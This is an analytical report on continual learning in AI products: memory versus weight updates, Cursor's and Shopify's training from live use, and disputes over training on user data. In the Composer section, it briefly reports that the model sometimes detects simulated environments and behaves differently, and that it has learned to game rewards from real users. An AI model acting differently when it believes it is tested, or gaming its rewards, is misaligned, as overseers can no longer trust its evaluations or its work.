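*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tests memory by comparing two kinds of task sequence. In a compositional sequence, the agent can reuse earlier solutions, evidence or procedures. For example, it might write a function that reads dates and later need it for a calendar program. A naive sequence doesn't guarantee that earlier work will be reusable. If a memory design helps only in compositional sequences, it is probably helping the agent reuse specific work rather than making it better in general.

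AgentCL, a benchmark by Shu and colleagues, measures an agent's gain on its first pass through a sequence of tasks. A second pass tests whether the agent can still use what it stored, and new tasks outside the sequence test whether its experience generalises. The highest coding accuracies recorded on the benchmark are 66.7 per cent on the first pass, 64.6 per cent on the second and 71.7 per cent on new tasks. The tasks differ, so these figures alone don't measure how much memory helped. Shu and colleagues found that naive sequences hardly distinguish one memory design from another. On new tasks, memory often gave little benefit and could make the agent worse.

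A benchmark can therefore make memory look useless if its tasks are unrelated, or may exaggerate memory's value if they are carefully connected. Real work falls between these extremes. The tasks a programmer does over months on one codebase are close to a compositional sequence, but the questions someone asks a chatbot about tax, a recipe and a rash are not.

### Memory and weight updates compared

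The few direct comparisons of memory and weight updates use small models. Fallah and colleagues had an attacker try to talk a model out of its rules. The attacks alone halved the rate at which the model followed its rules, from 54.3 per cent. Updating the weights through self-distillation nearly tripled the reduced rate, while using memory, in the form of earlier examples in the prompt, lowered it slightly further. The model that used examples also forgot more, losing 8.9 points on earlier scenarios compared with 4.2 for self-distillation.

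Weight updates had a much smaller advantage in other experiments. They beat written lessons in the prompt by about 3 percentage points in Microsoft's Sokoban test, and usually did little better than a prompt at matching a simulated user's simple preferences. Memory seems to be enough for facts and simple preferences that a model can apply as soon as it reads them. Weight updates help more with skills the model can't apply just by reading a description, such as resisting a persuasive attacker. Frontier models follow instructions much better than an 8-billion-parameter model, so memory may be enough for more of their work.

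The costs differ even more. Fable 5 launched at $10 per million input tokens. If a user has 500,000 tokens of history and the software sends all of it with each of 100 requests a day, the history alone costs $500 a day. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, but even a 90 per cent discount would still leave a cost of $50 a day. Notes of 2,000 tokens would cost $2 a day without any discount. On Continual Learning Bench, where the histories are shorter, Sonnet with its full history cost about 10 cents per problem, while ACE cost about 21 cents and learned much less.

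Separate weight updates for each user are also expensive. Fallah's system used two H100 graphics processors for one stream of tasks. If each rents for $2 an hour, running both all day would cost $96. A real service should cost much less per user, because many customers could share the processors and the small sets of added weights are cheap to store. A lesson trained into the weights also adds no tokens to later requests.

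That last advantage becomes very large when a lesson applies to everyone. At Fable 5's launch price, adding 2,000 tokens of advice to 100 million requests a day would cost $2 million a day before discounts. Training the advice into the shared weights spreads a single cost over all those requests. So notes are usually cheaper than weight updates for remembering one customer's habits, but not for teaching a skill to millions of people.

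Long contexts could still be enough, as some researchers argue, but current benchmarks are too short to settle the question. The longest sequence in Continual Learning Bench has 120 problems, while an assistant may handle thousands for one person. Asawa cautions that longer sequences could expose limits of keeping everything in context. He prefers weight updates, ideally in models that developers train from the start to keep learning. He presents that idea as a hypothesis, and the benchmark's published results don't yet include any method that updates weights.

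The benchmark accepts any kind of system, so researchers could run the same frontier model over thousands of related problems, once with notes and once with weight updates. If the version with notes learned almost as much and kept its gains when conditions changed, separate weights for each customer would be unnecessary. Frequent updates to the shared weights would also be unnecessary if the model could retrieve the few lessons it needed from a common library and do nearly as well as it would after training on everyone's feedback. Developers could still use their logs to train the next model, but they would have little reason to train on them within hours.

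## Products whose models are already updated from live use

Cursor trains two products, Composer and Cursor Tab, on its users' work within hours. It used the method on Tab first. Tab also has the simpler reward, which makes it easier to see how a user's reaction changes the model's weights.

### Cursor Tab

Cursor Tab predicts the next change to the code each time a programmer types a character or moves the cursor. The programmer can press the Tab key to accept the suggestion, or ignore it. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how Cursor turned these choices into a reward.

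In their simplified example, Tab should show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25 per cent chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward is positive only when p is above 0.25, so training favours showing nothing when p is lower. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code. GitHub's Copilot had reportedly used a separate small model to hide suggestions that users would probably reject, whereas Cursor changed Tab's own weights.

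The training algorithm relies on a result called the policy gradient theorem:

∇J = E [ R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s) ]

J is the average reward, s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's action, and R is the reward for that action. ∇ is the direction in which to change the weights. The average, E, must be taken over the current model's actions, π, so the data must be on-policy. Suppose Tab suggests renaming variables too often and users reject most of these suggestions. One update makes the suggestions rarer. If Cursor used the same rejections for a second update, the suggestions would become rarer still, even though the new model might already be making the right number.

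Cursor can only find out by releasing the new model. Releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step took one and a half to two hours.

The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If users had previously accepted 250 of every 1,000 suggestions, they would now accept about 253 of 790, and their rejections would fall from 750 to 537. Fewer unwanted suggestions make it easier to concentrate, but the nearly unchanged number of accepted ones suggests that Tab mostly learned when to make a suggestion, rather than how to write code that it couldn't write before.

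GitHub uses live reactions to help choose which model to release for Copilot's next-edit suggestions. This is more cautious than training on the reactions, as Cursor does. GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month and tests them offline, and then engineers at GitHub and Microsoft use them in their own work. GitHub gathers the live reactions last, when the most promising candidates handle a small percentage of real requests.

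### Composer's five-hour loop

Composer's training loop, which Jackson and colleagues described in March 2026, starts with a checkpoint that is already serving users. The editor records how users respond to the model's work, and Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards, which it uses to adjust all of the model's weights. Cursor then runs the new checkpoint through its test suites, including CursorBench, to check for significant regressions, and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours.

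The main attraction of live training is that real users are much harder to simulate than the computers they work on. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead on Composer 2, added that the model can sometimes detect that it is in a simulated environment and then behaves differently than in the product. Live training removes that difference, although Composer has also learned to game the rewards it gets from real users.

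Feedback from Composer's users is much noisier than feedback from a simulation. In simulated training, a model might make 16 or even 128 attempts at the same task, but a real user sees only one. If the user throws away Composer's edit, the task may have been nearly impossible or the edit may have been unusually bad. Comparing the edit with 15 other attempts would show which, but Cursor has only one, so it has to average over a very large batch of sessions before each update.

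The batch also has to come from the current checkpoint or one very close to it, so the training processors sit idle for long periods while users generate the data. Cassano called the live method "pretty inefficient". Simulated training avoids most of this waiting by overlapping new attempts with weight updates, though this makes the data slightly outdated. One simulated update takes 5 to 15 minutes, so a simulated run can make 20 to 60 updates during one live cycle.

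The live cycle may also get longer. Users currently react within about an hour of an edit, but an agent that works alone for several hours gets feedback less often. Jackson and colleagues expect that feedback to be clearer, because the user will be judging finished work. When interviewed, Cassano was trying to shorten the cycle but expected to lengthen it again as Composer took on longer tasks. If other developers face the same trade-off, the delay between use and update could grow even as more products learn from their users.

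### What the Composer 1.5 results show

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which give different users different versions of a product and compare the results. The tests ran in Auto, the setting that lets Cursor choose the model. Jackson and colleagues report that edits stayed in the codebase 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell by 10.3 per cent.

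All three changes are in the right direction. But Cursor hasn't published the baseline rates, the number of users or edits, the margins of error, or how long an edit had to last to count as kept. It is also unclear whether the percentages are relative changes or percentage points, and how many checkpoints it took to produce them. Cursor also didn't report what the same computing power would have achieved with more simulated tasks, which a developer would need to know to choose between training on those and training on live use.

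A rough calculation shows how much data a result like this requires. Assume, purely for illustration, that users normally keep 80 per cent of edits. A relative gain of 2.28 per cent would raise that to 81.8 per cent, a difference d of 0.01824. A common rule of thumb for the number of edits needed in each arm of the test is

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d² = 16 × 0.80 × 0.20 / 0.01824² ≈ 7,700

A test with about 15,400 edits across its two arms has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if there is none. A single user making 50 edits a day would take about 300 days to supply that many.

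Dissatisfied messages are rarer, so measuring a change in them takes more data. If one reply in ten drew such a message, a 3.13 per cent reduction would mean about three fewer per 1,000 replies, and confirming it would take around 147,000 replies in each arm. The true requirements are probably higher, because edits by the same person are not independent.

A company with a few dozen programmers would need weeks or months just to find out whether a private version of Composer was improving. Cursor is interested in making versions for particular organisations, but to tell sooner whether they were improving, it would need to find larger effects than these or get more information from each session.

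### How much of Composer 2 came from simulation

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* doesn't list live use among the model's training phases. Continued pretraining and simulated sessions together raised the base model, Kimi K2.5, from 36.0 to 61.3 per cent on CursorBench. Cursor runs that benchmark with the tools Composer trained on, so its scores may overstate the model's ability. On two public benchmarks, the gains were 8.6 and 14.4 points.

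Cursor did a lot of engineering to make these simulations realistic. Each attempt ran on a virtual machine with a full development environment, including a browser, and Cursor kept a shadow copy of its own backend so that the tools would behave as they do in the product. Its platform can start more than 500 of these machines a second in each cluster. The mix of tasks reflected what users most often ask for, and Composer never trained on the same task twice. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that Cursor buys no environments from outside suppliers, because GitHub already has a huge number of projects that Cursor can turn into working environments.

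Users' work may still have reached Composer 2 indirectly. Cassano agreed when the interviewer suggested that Cursor sees so much coding that it has enough data to train at almost pretraining scale. Training on that data would be learning from logs, with a much longer delay than the live loop.

A few weeks after Composer 2's release, Cassano said that Cursor was still shipping updated versions every few hours. He also said that live training couldn't have built the model, because people don't use a bad model and so it gets no feedback. Composer first had to learn to reason and use tools in simulation. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which helped Cursor with the infrastructure, called the live stage the "cherry on top". Cassano hoped that it would one day contribute more.

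### From Composer 2.5 to Grok

The next version, Composer 2.5, relied even more on simulation. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, it started from the same Kimi K2.5 weights as Composer 2 but trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks. Composer had begun to solve most of its training problems, so Cursor needed harder ones. In one type of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working codebase, and Composer has to rebuild it so that the original tests pass.

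Cursor also added a form of self-distillation. In a session with hundreds of tool calls, one attempt to use a tool that doesn't exist hardly affects the final reward, so Cursor inserts a reminder of the available tools at that point and uses it as the extra information. Kleine Buening and colleagues had used real users' complaints for this purpose, but Cursor creates the hints itself.

The announcement doesn't mention the live loop. Neither does *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an independent summary that describes Composer 2.5 as following the Composer 2 recipe. Cursor may have kept the loop running, but it credited the model's improvement to simulated tasks and new ways of learning from them.

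By then Cursor was working with SpaceX, whose AI division makes the Grok models. Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company. The editor became Grok Build on 30 November (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*) but kept the software that runs its agents.

Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes training that model on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of developers working with agents. Grok 4.6 was trained further on anonymised Cursor workflow data, according to SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026). The newest of that data dates from June, and the model came out on 12 August, at least six weeks later. Most of the other new material was curated. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* lists model-generated data, demonstrations written by Grok 4.5 and a wide range of RL tasks. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* attributes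 that model's gains to a larger base model and a longer RL run on problems that take many hours.

The one hint of faster updates is in SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), since revised to cover Grok 4.6. It gives June 2026 as the latest date for training data and adds that the model is "continuously refined on new data after this date". This could mean that the deployed model keeps learning from live use, but it could equally mean that SpaceXAI keeps training successors. The model card reports test results for "the final deployed checkpoint", which suggests that the weights were fixed at release.

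Grok would also be harder to train this way. Composer works inside one editor, where Cursor can see what happens to each edit. SpaceXAI sells Grok 4.6 through an API, add-ins for Microsoft Office and several other companies' platforms, so it will often be unable to tell whether a customer kept the result. Cursor may have continued this training in its smaller models, since it kept Composer 2.5 on sale beside Grok 4.5 and promised more models of that size, but there is no public evidence that Grok was trained this way.

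Using so much of its own data has already caused Cursor one problem. An old snapshot of the company's codebase accidentally got into Grok 4.5's training data, which gave the model an unfair advantage on CursorBench. The same benchmark is used in Composer's loop to check whether a new checkpoint is safe to release, so a similar leak could hide a regression.

### Shopify's daily repairs

Shopify, which provides software for online shops, updates its assistant's model mainly using conversations that went wrong. The assistant answers merchants' questions about their own stores, such as which products are almost out of stock, by writing a database query, running it and explaining the result. The assistant handles up to 2,000 requests a minute.

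A model scores anonymised conversations for qualities such as completeness and safety. When a conversation scores badly, several frontier models criticise it and another combines their criticisms into a single instruction. The system inserts this instruction before the user's message and replays the conversation from there. The new version becomes training material if it passes, and human experts correct it if it fails.

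Each day, Shopify trains a smaller model to imitate all the repaired conversations collected so far, keeping the older ones to limit forgetting. It then applies reinforcement learning, with the judge's scores as the reward. Unlike in Composer's live loop, the model can attempt each question several times at this stage, because looking up stock levels changes nothing in the shop.

The training depends on how well the judge rates conversations. Shopify recommends starting with two experts who separately rate 25 random conversations, and rewriting the criteria if the experts agree barely more often than chance would predict. It also checks whether the judge would have picked the winners of earlier A/B tests. This check loosely ties the judge to what merchants did, but a merchant's reaction to a particular answer isn't part of the reward.

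Shopify estimates that serving this traffic would cost $27 million a year with a frontier model, compared with about $1 million with its own. It reports that its model gives better answers than the frontier model, but publishes no quality scores. The saving comes from using a small specialised model, and Shopify might have achieved most of it by training that model once. Shopify would need to compare the current model with one that stopped learning a few months earlier to show what daily learning adds.

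### Robots and cars

Jackson and colleagues point out that developers can simulate coding much more faithfully than robotics, so a robot's developer should have more to learn from deployment. But a robot's mistakes can injure somebody, whereas a bad code edit wastes a few minutes of a programmer's time. Poor simulators also make it harder to test a new checkpoint before release.

A company with a fleet of robots or cars would therefore have good reason to learn from logs, by collecting recordings from the machines, training the next version centrally and testing it for a long time. Sending out new weights every few hours would make sense only for low-risk tasks, such as sorting parcels, where a machine can detect its own failures.

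### Where each product fits

The products differ most in where the reward comes from.

| Product | Source of tasks | Source of reward | Time between updates | Form of learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Live editing | Accepted and rejected suggestions | 1.5 to 2 hours | Frequent checkpoints |
| Composer's live loop | Live coding sessions | Users' reactions | About 5 hours | Frequent tested checkpoints |
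| Shopify's assistant | Failed live conversations, replayed | A judge model | Trained daily | Between frequent checkpoints and curated data |
| Grok 4.5 and 4.6 | Cursor's records and built environments | Mostly built environments | One release to the next | Logs used for the next model |

Cursor describes testing Composer between training and release, but mentions no such test for Tab. If there was none, Tab came closer than Composer to continuous updating, though in a setting where a bad code suggestion does little harm.

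Shopify is harder to classify. Its tasks come from real merchants, but models repair the conversations and another model scores them, so much of the training signal counts as curated data. Shopify also doesn't say how often it deploys the model it trains each day.

None of these products changes its weights continuously or keeps separate weights for each customer. In *Scaling up Continual Learning* (2026), Ronak Malde calls the present stage "pseudo-continual learning" because data arrives continuously but training still happens in batches. Malde founded Trajectory, a start-up that helps other companies train on their products' records. Its early customers include Harvey, Decagon and Rogo, so interest in the method extends beyond coding tools.

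Malde also found that self-distillation, which worked well in the small experiments, became unstable in a model with 120 billion weights on tasks with 50 to 100 tool calls. The version of the model that had seen the hint kept pushing the other to turn back from a path it had already taken, and training filled the other's reasoning with words like "wait" and "but". It helped to give less weight to steps where the two versions strongly disagreed. Malde reports that the model then did better than one trained with ordinary RL on a benchmark of long office tasks, though he gives no scores. The harder problem is combining thousands of live sessions before the model that produced them is out of date. Malde said a complete solution was still far away.

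## What frontier developers disclose about training on user data

A developer needs permission before it can train a model on users' live sessions. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, last updated in March 2026, OpenAI trains ChatGPT further on people's conversations unless they opt out. It excludes temporary chats, which create no history or memories. OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data, or on anything sent through its API, unless the organisation chooses to share it.

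Anthropic asks individual users to decide, under the terms it announced in 2025 in Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*.

| Service | Training on conversations | What the customer can change |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and OpenAI's other services for individuals | Yes, unless the user opts out | The setting; temporary chats |
| ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise and OpenAI's API | No, by default | The organisation can opt in |
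| Claude Free, Pro and Max, including Claude Code | If the user allows it | The setting; deleting a chat keeps it out of future training |
| Claude for Work, Government and Education, and Anthropic's API | Outside the 2025 change | – |

Google also trains on chats with its Gemini apps, and SpaceXAI on work done in Cursor.

### Anthropic's 2025 change

Anthropic gave existing users until 8 October 2025 to choose whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions. After that date, they had to choose before they could keep using Claude. New users choose when they sign up, and anyone can change the setting later.

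The change covers Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, when used with a Free, Pro or Max account. These sessions are probably more useful to an AI developer than ordinary chats, since they can contain tool calls, error messages and test results as well as the user's opinion. Whether a session is covered depends on the account. A programmer who fixes a bug with Claude Code on a personal Max plan can let Anthropic train on the session, but the consumer terms don't apply to a colleague who fixes the same bug through Claude for Work, or to anyone who uses Claude through the API, including through Amazon's or Google's cloud services.

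If a user lets Anthropic train on their data, the company keeps it for five years instead of 30 days. The longer period applies to new conversations, old ones the user resumes, and any feedback users submit about Claude's replies.

Five years is much longer than a fast training loop needs, since Cursor's five-hour cycle could run 144 times within the old 30-day limit. A developer needs years of records if it plans to train later models on them, and a coding session from late 2025 could still help train a model in 2030. Anthropic told users that their data would help "future Claude models" with coding, analysis and reasoning, which also suggests that it planned to train successors rather than update the model they were using. The retention period doesn't prove this, because a company that wanted to do both would ask for the longer period anyway.

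OpenAI's wording is less clear about timing. *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists "improvement after deployment" as a stage of development, but OpenAI doesn't describe changing a model's weights while people use it. The improvement could come from training a new checkpoint after release.

### Whether Claude had learned from a biologist's chats

A company that has a user's permission to train on a conversation might never do so. In September 2026, a dispute over an enzyme led Anthropic to make an unusually direct statement about what it had done.

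Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had found a new enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and hadn't yet published its findings. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog*, the team had used Anthropic's models regularly for three of those years and had given Claude important findings about the enzymes. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used these findings to train later models.

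Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reply to The New York Times. The company said that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts" and that its molecular biology team had no access to them.

The reply doesn't specify a version of Claude, so it could be read in several ways. On the broadest reading, no Claude model had ever been trained on a user's conversation, even though Anthropic had been asking for permission for a year. That would be striking evidence against a shift toward learning from live deployment, at least at one leading developer. Anthropic could have used the data only to improve its systems for detecting harmful content, which was another purpose for which it had requested the data.

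Anthropic may instead have meant only the model that searched for the enzymes, in which case we can't infer anything about its other models from the reply. It may also have meant only unaltered transcripts. A developer can filter a conversation, remove personal details, or turn a user's complaint into a new task, and might not call the result a transcript. The narrower readings seem more likely, if only because Anthropic was answering a question about one discovery. But the broad reading is what the words plainly mean, and nothing in the published statement contradicts it.

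Mestre's own chats may not have been available for training. He said his team had known about a key feature of the enzymes for more than a year, so the team may have discussed the enzymes with Claude before the new terms began. In that case, the terms would cover those chats only if someone had reopened them from a consumer account and agreed to training.

### OpenAI's answers to mathematicians

Earlier the same month, OpenAI faced a similar question and answered it differently. On 8 September it published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on closely related problems and putting their drafts into OpenAI's Codex.

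Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. According to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, OpenAI's staff told him that the model hadn't looked up user data. He asked again about training and got no answer.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) denied that the company's researchers or agents had seen the pair's work before its release. It said de-identified data from the pair's use of OpenAI's products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that the company couldn't rule this out. A day later, OpenAI told The New York Times that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system, "including training".

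The second answer is firmer but covers much less. It leaves out Alpöge's prompts and anything Buckmaster wrote more than two months earlier. It may also indicate how fast OpenAI learns from its users. The model had been in training since 28 August, so with a loop like Cursor's, prompts from July and August could easily have reached it. User data may take longer than two months to get into a model. Alternatively, Buckmaster's settings may have excluded his prompts, in which case the answer gives no information about speed.

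OpenAI's admission suggests that it trains on data of this kind and can't always trace whose work contributed. None of this suggests that OpenAI copied the proof. OpenAI points out that the two groups' proofs differ significantly, as do their results on the related Euler equations.

Another mathematician, Thom, had already asked OpenAI the same two questions about his months of work in ChatGPT on a different problem. OpenAI replied in one line that it had not happened. Thom argues that this reply addressed only direct access, and Notebookcheck reports that he now considers it dishonest. Access is easier to check because a company can look up who opened a file. If the company removes names from conversations before training, it may no longer have the record it would need to answer the question about training.

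### What the companies leave out

The companies' published lists of training sources are the clearest evidence that they train on users' data, because the lists identify what was used, while terms of service only permit the use. But a listing doesn't show how much a source contributed, which could be a tenth of the post-training data or almost none of it.

Cursor's figure of trillions of tokens for Grok 4.5 is the closest any company has come to disclosing how much user data went into a model. The figure doesn't show what share of the training data came from users, and much of that data may be code that a model would have learned from anyway. No company has published a comparison of a model trained with and without its users' data.

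It would also help to know what developers train on from each session, which could be the user's words, whether the user kept the result, or another model's score for the whole conversation. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* describes a leak of Claude Code's source, which appears to include a scan of users' prompts for signs of frustration. Anthropic could use such a scan as a training reward, but it could just as easily use it only to monitor the product. The leaked code shows that Anthropic can detect frustration, but it doesn't show that any model has trained on that signal.

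It is also unknown how many users agree to let developers train on their conversations. If most users of professional tools refuse, or work through business accounts, the training data will over-represent casual questions, even if many conversations remain.

### The developers' own staff

A developer faces fewer of these limits when its own employees use its models. It already has access to their code, experiments and results. The employees are experts in the work, can explain what went wrong, and can use a new model months before customers do. Anthropic already allows training on this early use.

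OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how much the company's staff use agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at API prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. The research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Until June, agents had worked fewer hours in total than humans.

To see how much feedback this could produce, suppose that a company has 1,000 researchers and that each task takes an agent two hours. The agents would complete about 12,400 tasks a day (1,000 × 3.1 × 8 / 2). If a quarter of them had a clear outcome, the company would have 3,100 results a day. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 50 to 53 per cent takes about

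n ≈ 16 × 0.50 × 0.50 / 0.03² ≈ 4,400

results for each version of the model, or a day and a half of work. The number of researchers and the share of clear outcomes are made up, but a staff of roughly this size could give a company enough feedback to compare new checkpoints every few days, without using any customer's data.

OpenAI already looks for such outcomes. It used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at researchers' tasks, counting only tasks whose outcomes it could determine. Success generally rose between January and July. A researcher had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Each intervention is an expert's correction at a known point in the work, which self-distillation can use. OpenAI published these figures to show how quickly its research is speeding up, and doesn't say that it trains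 on the sessions.

The Navier–Stokes effort shows how much material one internal project can generate. Across all the problems they attempted, OpenAI's agents wrote about 300 billion tokens in a few days, nearly as many as the 330 billion tokens of demonstrations in the final fine-tuning of the largest K2-Horizon model. The outcome could also be checked, because GPT-6 Astra translated the winning proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step. Partway through, OpenAI moved the agents to a further-trained version of their model. OpenAI doesn't say that this version had learned from the agents' work, but the switch shows that staff can get new weights within days, without waiting for a public release.

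Staff use would mainly improve models at what the staff do. Davidson, the researcher at Forethought, thinks automating AI research may require better data on skills such as research taste, the judgement of which ideas are worth pursuing. The internal records at OpenAI contain little data of that kind, because high-level planning accounts for a minimal fraction of the tokens its agents write. Far more go on code, troubleshooting and monitoring training runs. The records are even less useful for teaching a model to handle work outside AI research, such as a tax return or a hospital rota.

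Davidson also expects companies to use their access to study where the AI fails at research. They would then have AI systems think at length to write better demonstrations, or build tests and RL environments for the missing skill. The model would then learn mostly from curated data, and companies would use the live work to decide what to build. Staff sessions with an unreleased model also don't count as deployment. The first large source of real work in training may therefore hardly look like a shift to live use, even though the method would be almost the same. A company that had perfected it on its own staff could later offer it to customers.

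### Confidential work and deleted conversations

Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American users of ChatGPT, and 82 per cent rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a larger share than for email or social media posts. Yet nearly half had discussed their health with a chatbot, and over a third had discussed their finances. People's worries evidently don't stop them from using these products, so developers that allow training by default will probably collect a lot of data that users consider private.

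Businesses have more to lose than individual users, and they can negotiate. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the question of whether AI companies are competing with their own customers. A drug company that shares unpublished results with a model has to consider that the model's developer may run a biology laboratory, as Anthropic now does.

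The local knowledge that makes live use attractive as a source of training data is often what customers most want to keep secret, and the usual safeguard doesn't do much to protect it. Anthropic filters or obscures sensitive data before using it, and OpenAI refers to de-identified data. Removing Mestre's name from a conversation would protect his identity but not his valuable secret, the enzyme. A filter that also removed the enzyme would leave little worth learning. The same goes for a company's repair schedule or a mathematician's half-finished proof.

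When a user deletes a conversation, Anthropic promises not to use it for future training, but the deletion doesn't remove anything from a model that has already learned from it. All of a model's abilities share the same weights, so there is no separate piece to delete. To be certain of removing one conversation, a developer would have to return to a checkpoint saved before the model trained on it and repeat all the later training without it. A court or regulator that ordered the removal of somebody's data would face the same difficulty.

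More frequent training makes user data harder to remove. A user who regrets sharing something may have months to delete it if the developer trains on its logs once a year, but only about five hours if the developer trains every five hours. At that rate, a deletion request made after 30 days would require the developer to redo 144 updates, because each builds on the one before.

Notes and private weights are much easier to withdraw because a developer can delete them when a contract ends. A bank or drug company might therefore accept a model that learns from its staff, as long as what it learns stays in weights that no other customer uses. The developer would then lose the benefit of pooling feedback across customers.

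## Forecasts and investments by researchers and companies

Companies' own rules limit how much of their users' work they can train on, but Patel expects models to improve mostly through this work, and less through training before release, within about a year. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes how models might learn by the end of 2027. An AI could work alongside someone for a full week without running out of context, and the user would then give it a thumbs up or a thumbs down. If it got a thumbs up, the developer would train the week's lessons into the base model, perhaps by self-distillation. The model would get better at work just outside its earlier training, so users could give it work a little further out the next time.

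Patel gives no probability for this forecast, but a developer could test it. For example, a company might release a model that completes 50 per cent of a set of office tasks. If a year of learning from users raised that to 60 per cent, and a successor trained on new curated data then reached 75 per cent, Patel would be wrong, because live use would account for only 10 of the 25 points gained.

As of early December 2026, only about 56 weeks remain until the end of 2027. If each round takes a week of work and another week of training and testing, a developer that started immediately would complete about 28 rounds. No large developer has publicly described a general assistant that learns this way. The scheme also seems to waste thumbs-down answers, which are rarer and more informative, since Patel describes only what would follow a thumbs up.

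### Doubts from Oxford and from Lambert

An author at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative took nearly the opposite view in January 2026, writing that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models and was "pretty far by AI timelines". The author didn't say how long that meant, and people who expect superhuman AI within a few years might call two years far away. Eleven months later, the forecast still holds for the kind of learning the author had in mind, in which a model's weights change continuously while it serves users. Composer's five-hour loop doesn't contradict it, because Cursor tests each checkpoint before release. Patel's weekly rounds would also leave time for tests, so both forecasts could prove right.

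Lambert made a more specific forecast on Interconnects in mid-2025. He expected developers to run reinforcement learning for longer and to release checkpoints from partway through, after some extra safety training. He thought models would improve so often that it would feel like continual learning, although they would be learning from RL environments rather than from their users. His forecast has held up well. For example, Cursor credited Composer 2.5's gains largely to synthetic tasks.

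Lambert also wrote that major gains from updating models on their use would require an algorithmic breakthrough, and that nobody could predict one. Within a year, Cursor's Composer model was learning from its users through ordinary reinforcement learning. But Cursor reported improvements of only 2 or 3 per cent in how users responded to its work, so Lambert can fairly say that the major gains haven't arrived.

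In another post for Interconnects, he argues that developers don't need the breakthrough, because continued scaling will produce something indistinguishable from the way people learn. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in Transformer, thinks models would transform the world even if they never learned continually. Patel disagrees, and in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026) he still argued that AI can't do whole jobs as competently as people if it can carry only written notes from one session to the next.

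### Predictions for 2026

People at Anthropic sounded more confident than Lambert. In August 2025 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a prominent researcher there, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer.

With less than four weeks of the year left, Douglas's prediction looks wrong on the public evidence. Even the best system on Continual Learning Bench achieved far less than the possible gain. Those results don't include the newest models, and "satisfying" is vague enough that Douglas might count something Anthropic hasn't released. But no developer has publicly shown a frontier model that learns on the job as reliably as a new employee.

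Amodei gave no date, so nobody can score his remark, as with many other forecasts on this subject. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thinks the field is "three or four or five" big papers away. The keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) raises the possibility that widely deployed agents will soon learn this way. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that updating weights this way may be closer than people commonly assume. Ali Behrouz, lead author of Google's Nested Learning paper, doubted that his own work would be enough.

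In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel predicted that the labs would probably release something in 2026 that they called continual learning, and that it would be real progress. He was about half right. Cursor's live loop is real progress, but Cursor called it real-time RL and wasn't one of the leading labs. The other candidate is Grok 4.2, which xAI released as a public beta in February. *AGI Progress Journal* (2026), a running log of AI news, describes it as a "rapid learning" design with weekly improvements. That is close to the label Patel had in mind, but xAI had published no benchmark results at that point, and the weekly improvements could come from simulated tasks as easily as from users.

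Patel thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years, so nobody can check that part of his forecast until the 2030s. It is consistent with what he expected for 2027, because models could improve mainly through live use while still learning much less from each day's work than a person does.

He also doubted that the first lab to make continual learning work would pull far ahead, because he expected other labs to copy the method soon and each extra deployment to teach the model less. The first thousand AI consultants might learn a great deal from their clients, but the millionth would rarely see anything important that the others had missed. If so, a company with a billion users would learn less than 100 times as much as one with ten million. Eventually, more live data would hardly help developers, at least for common kinds of work.

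### Whether AI could automate research without it

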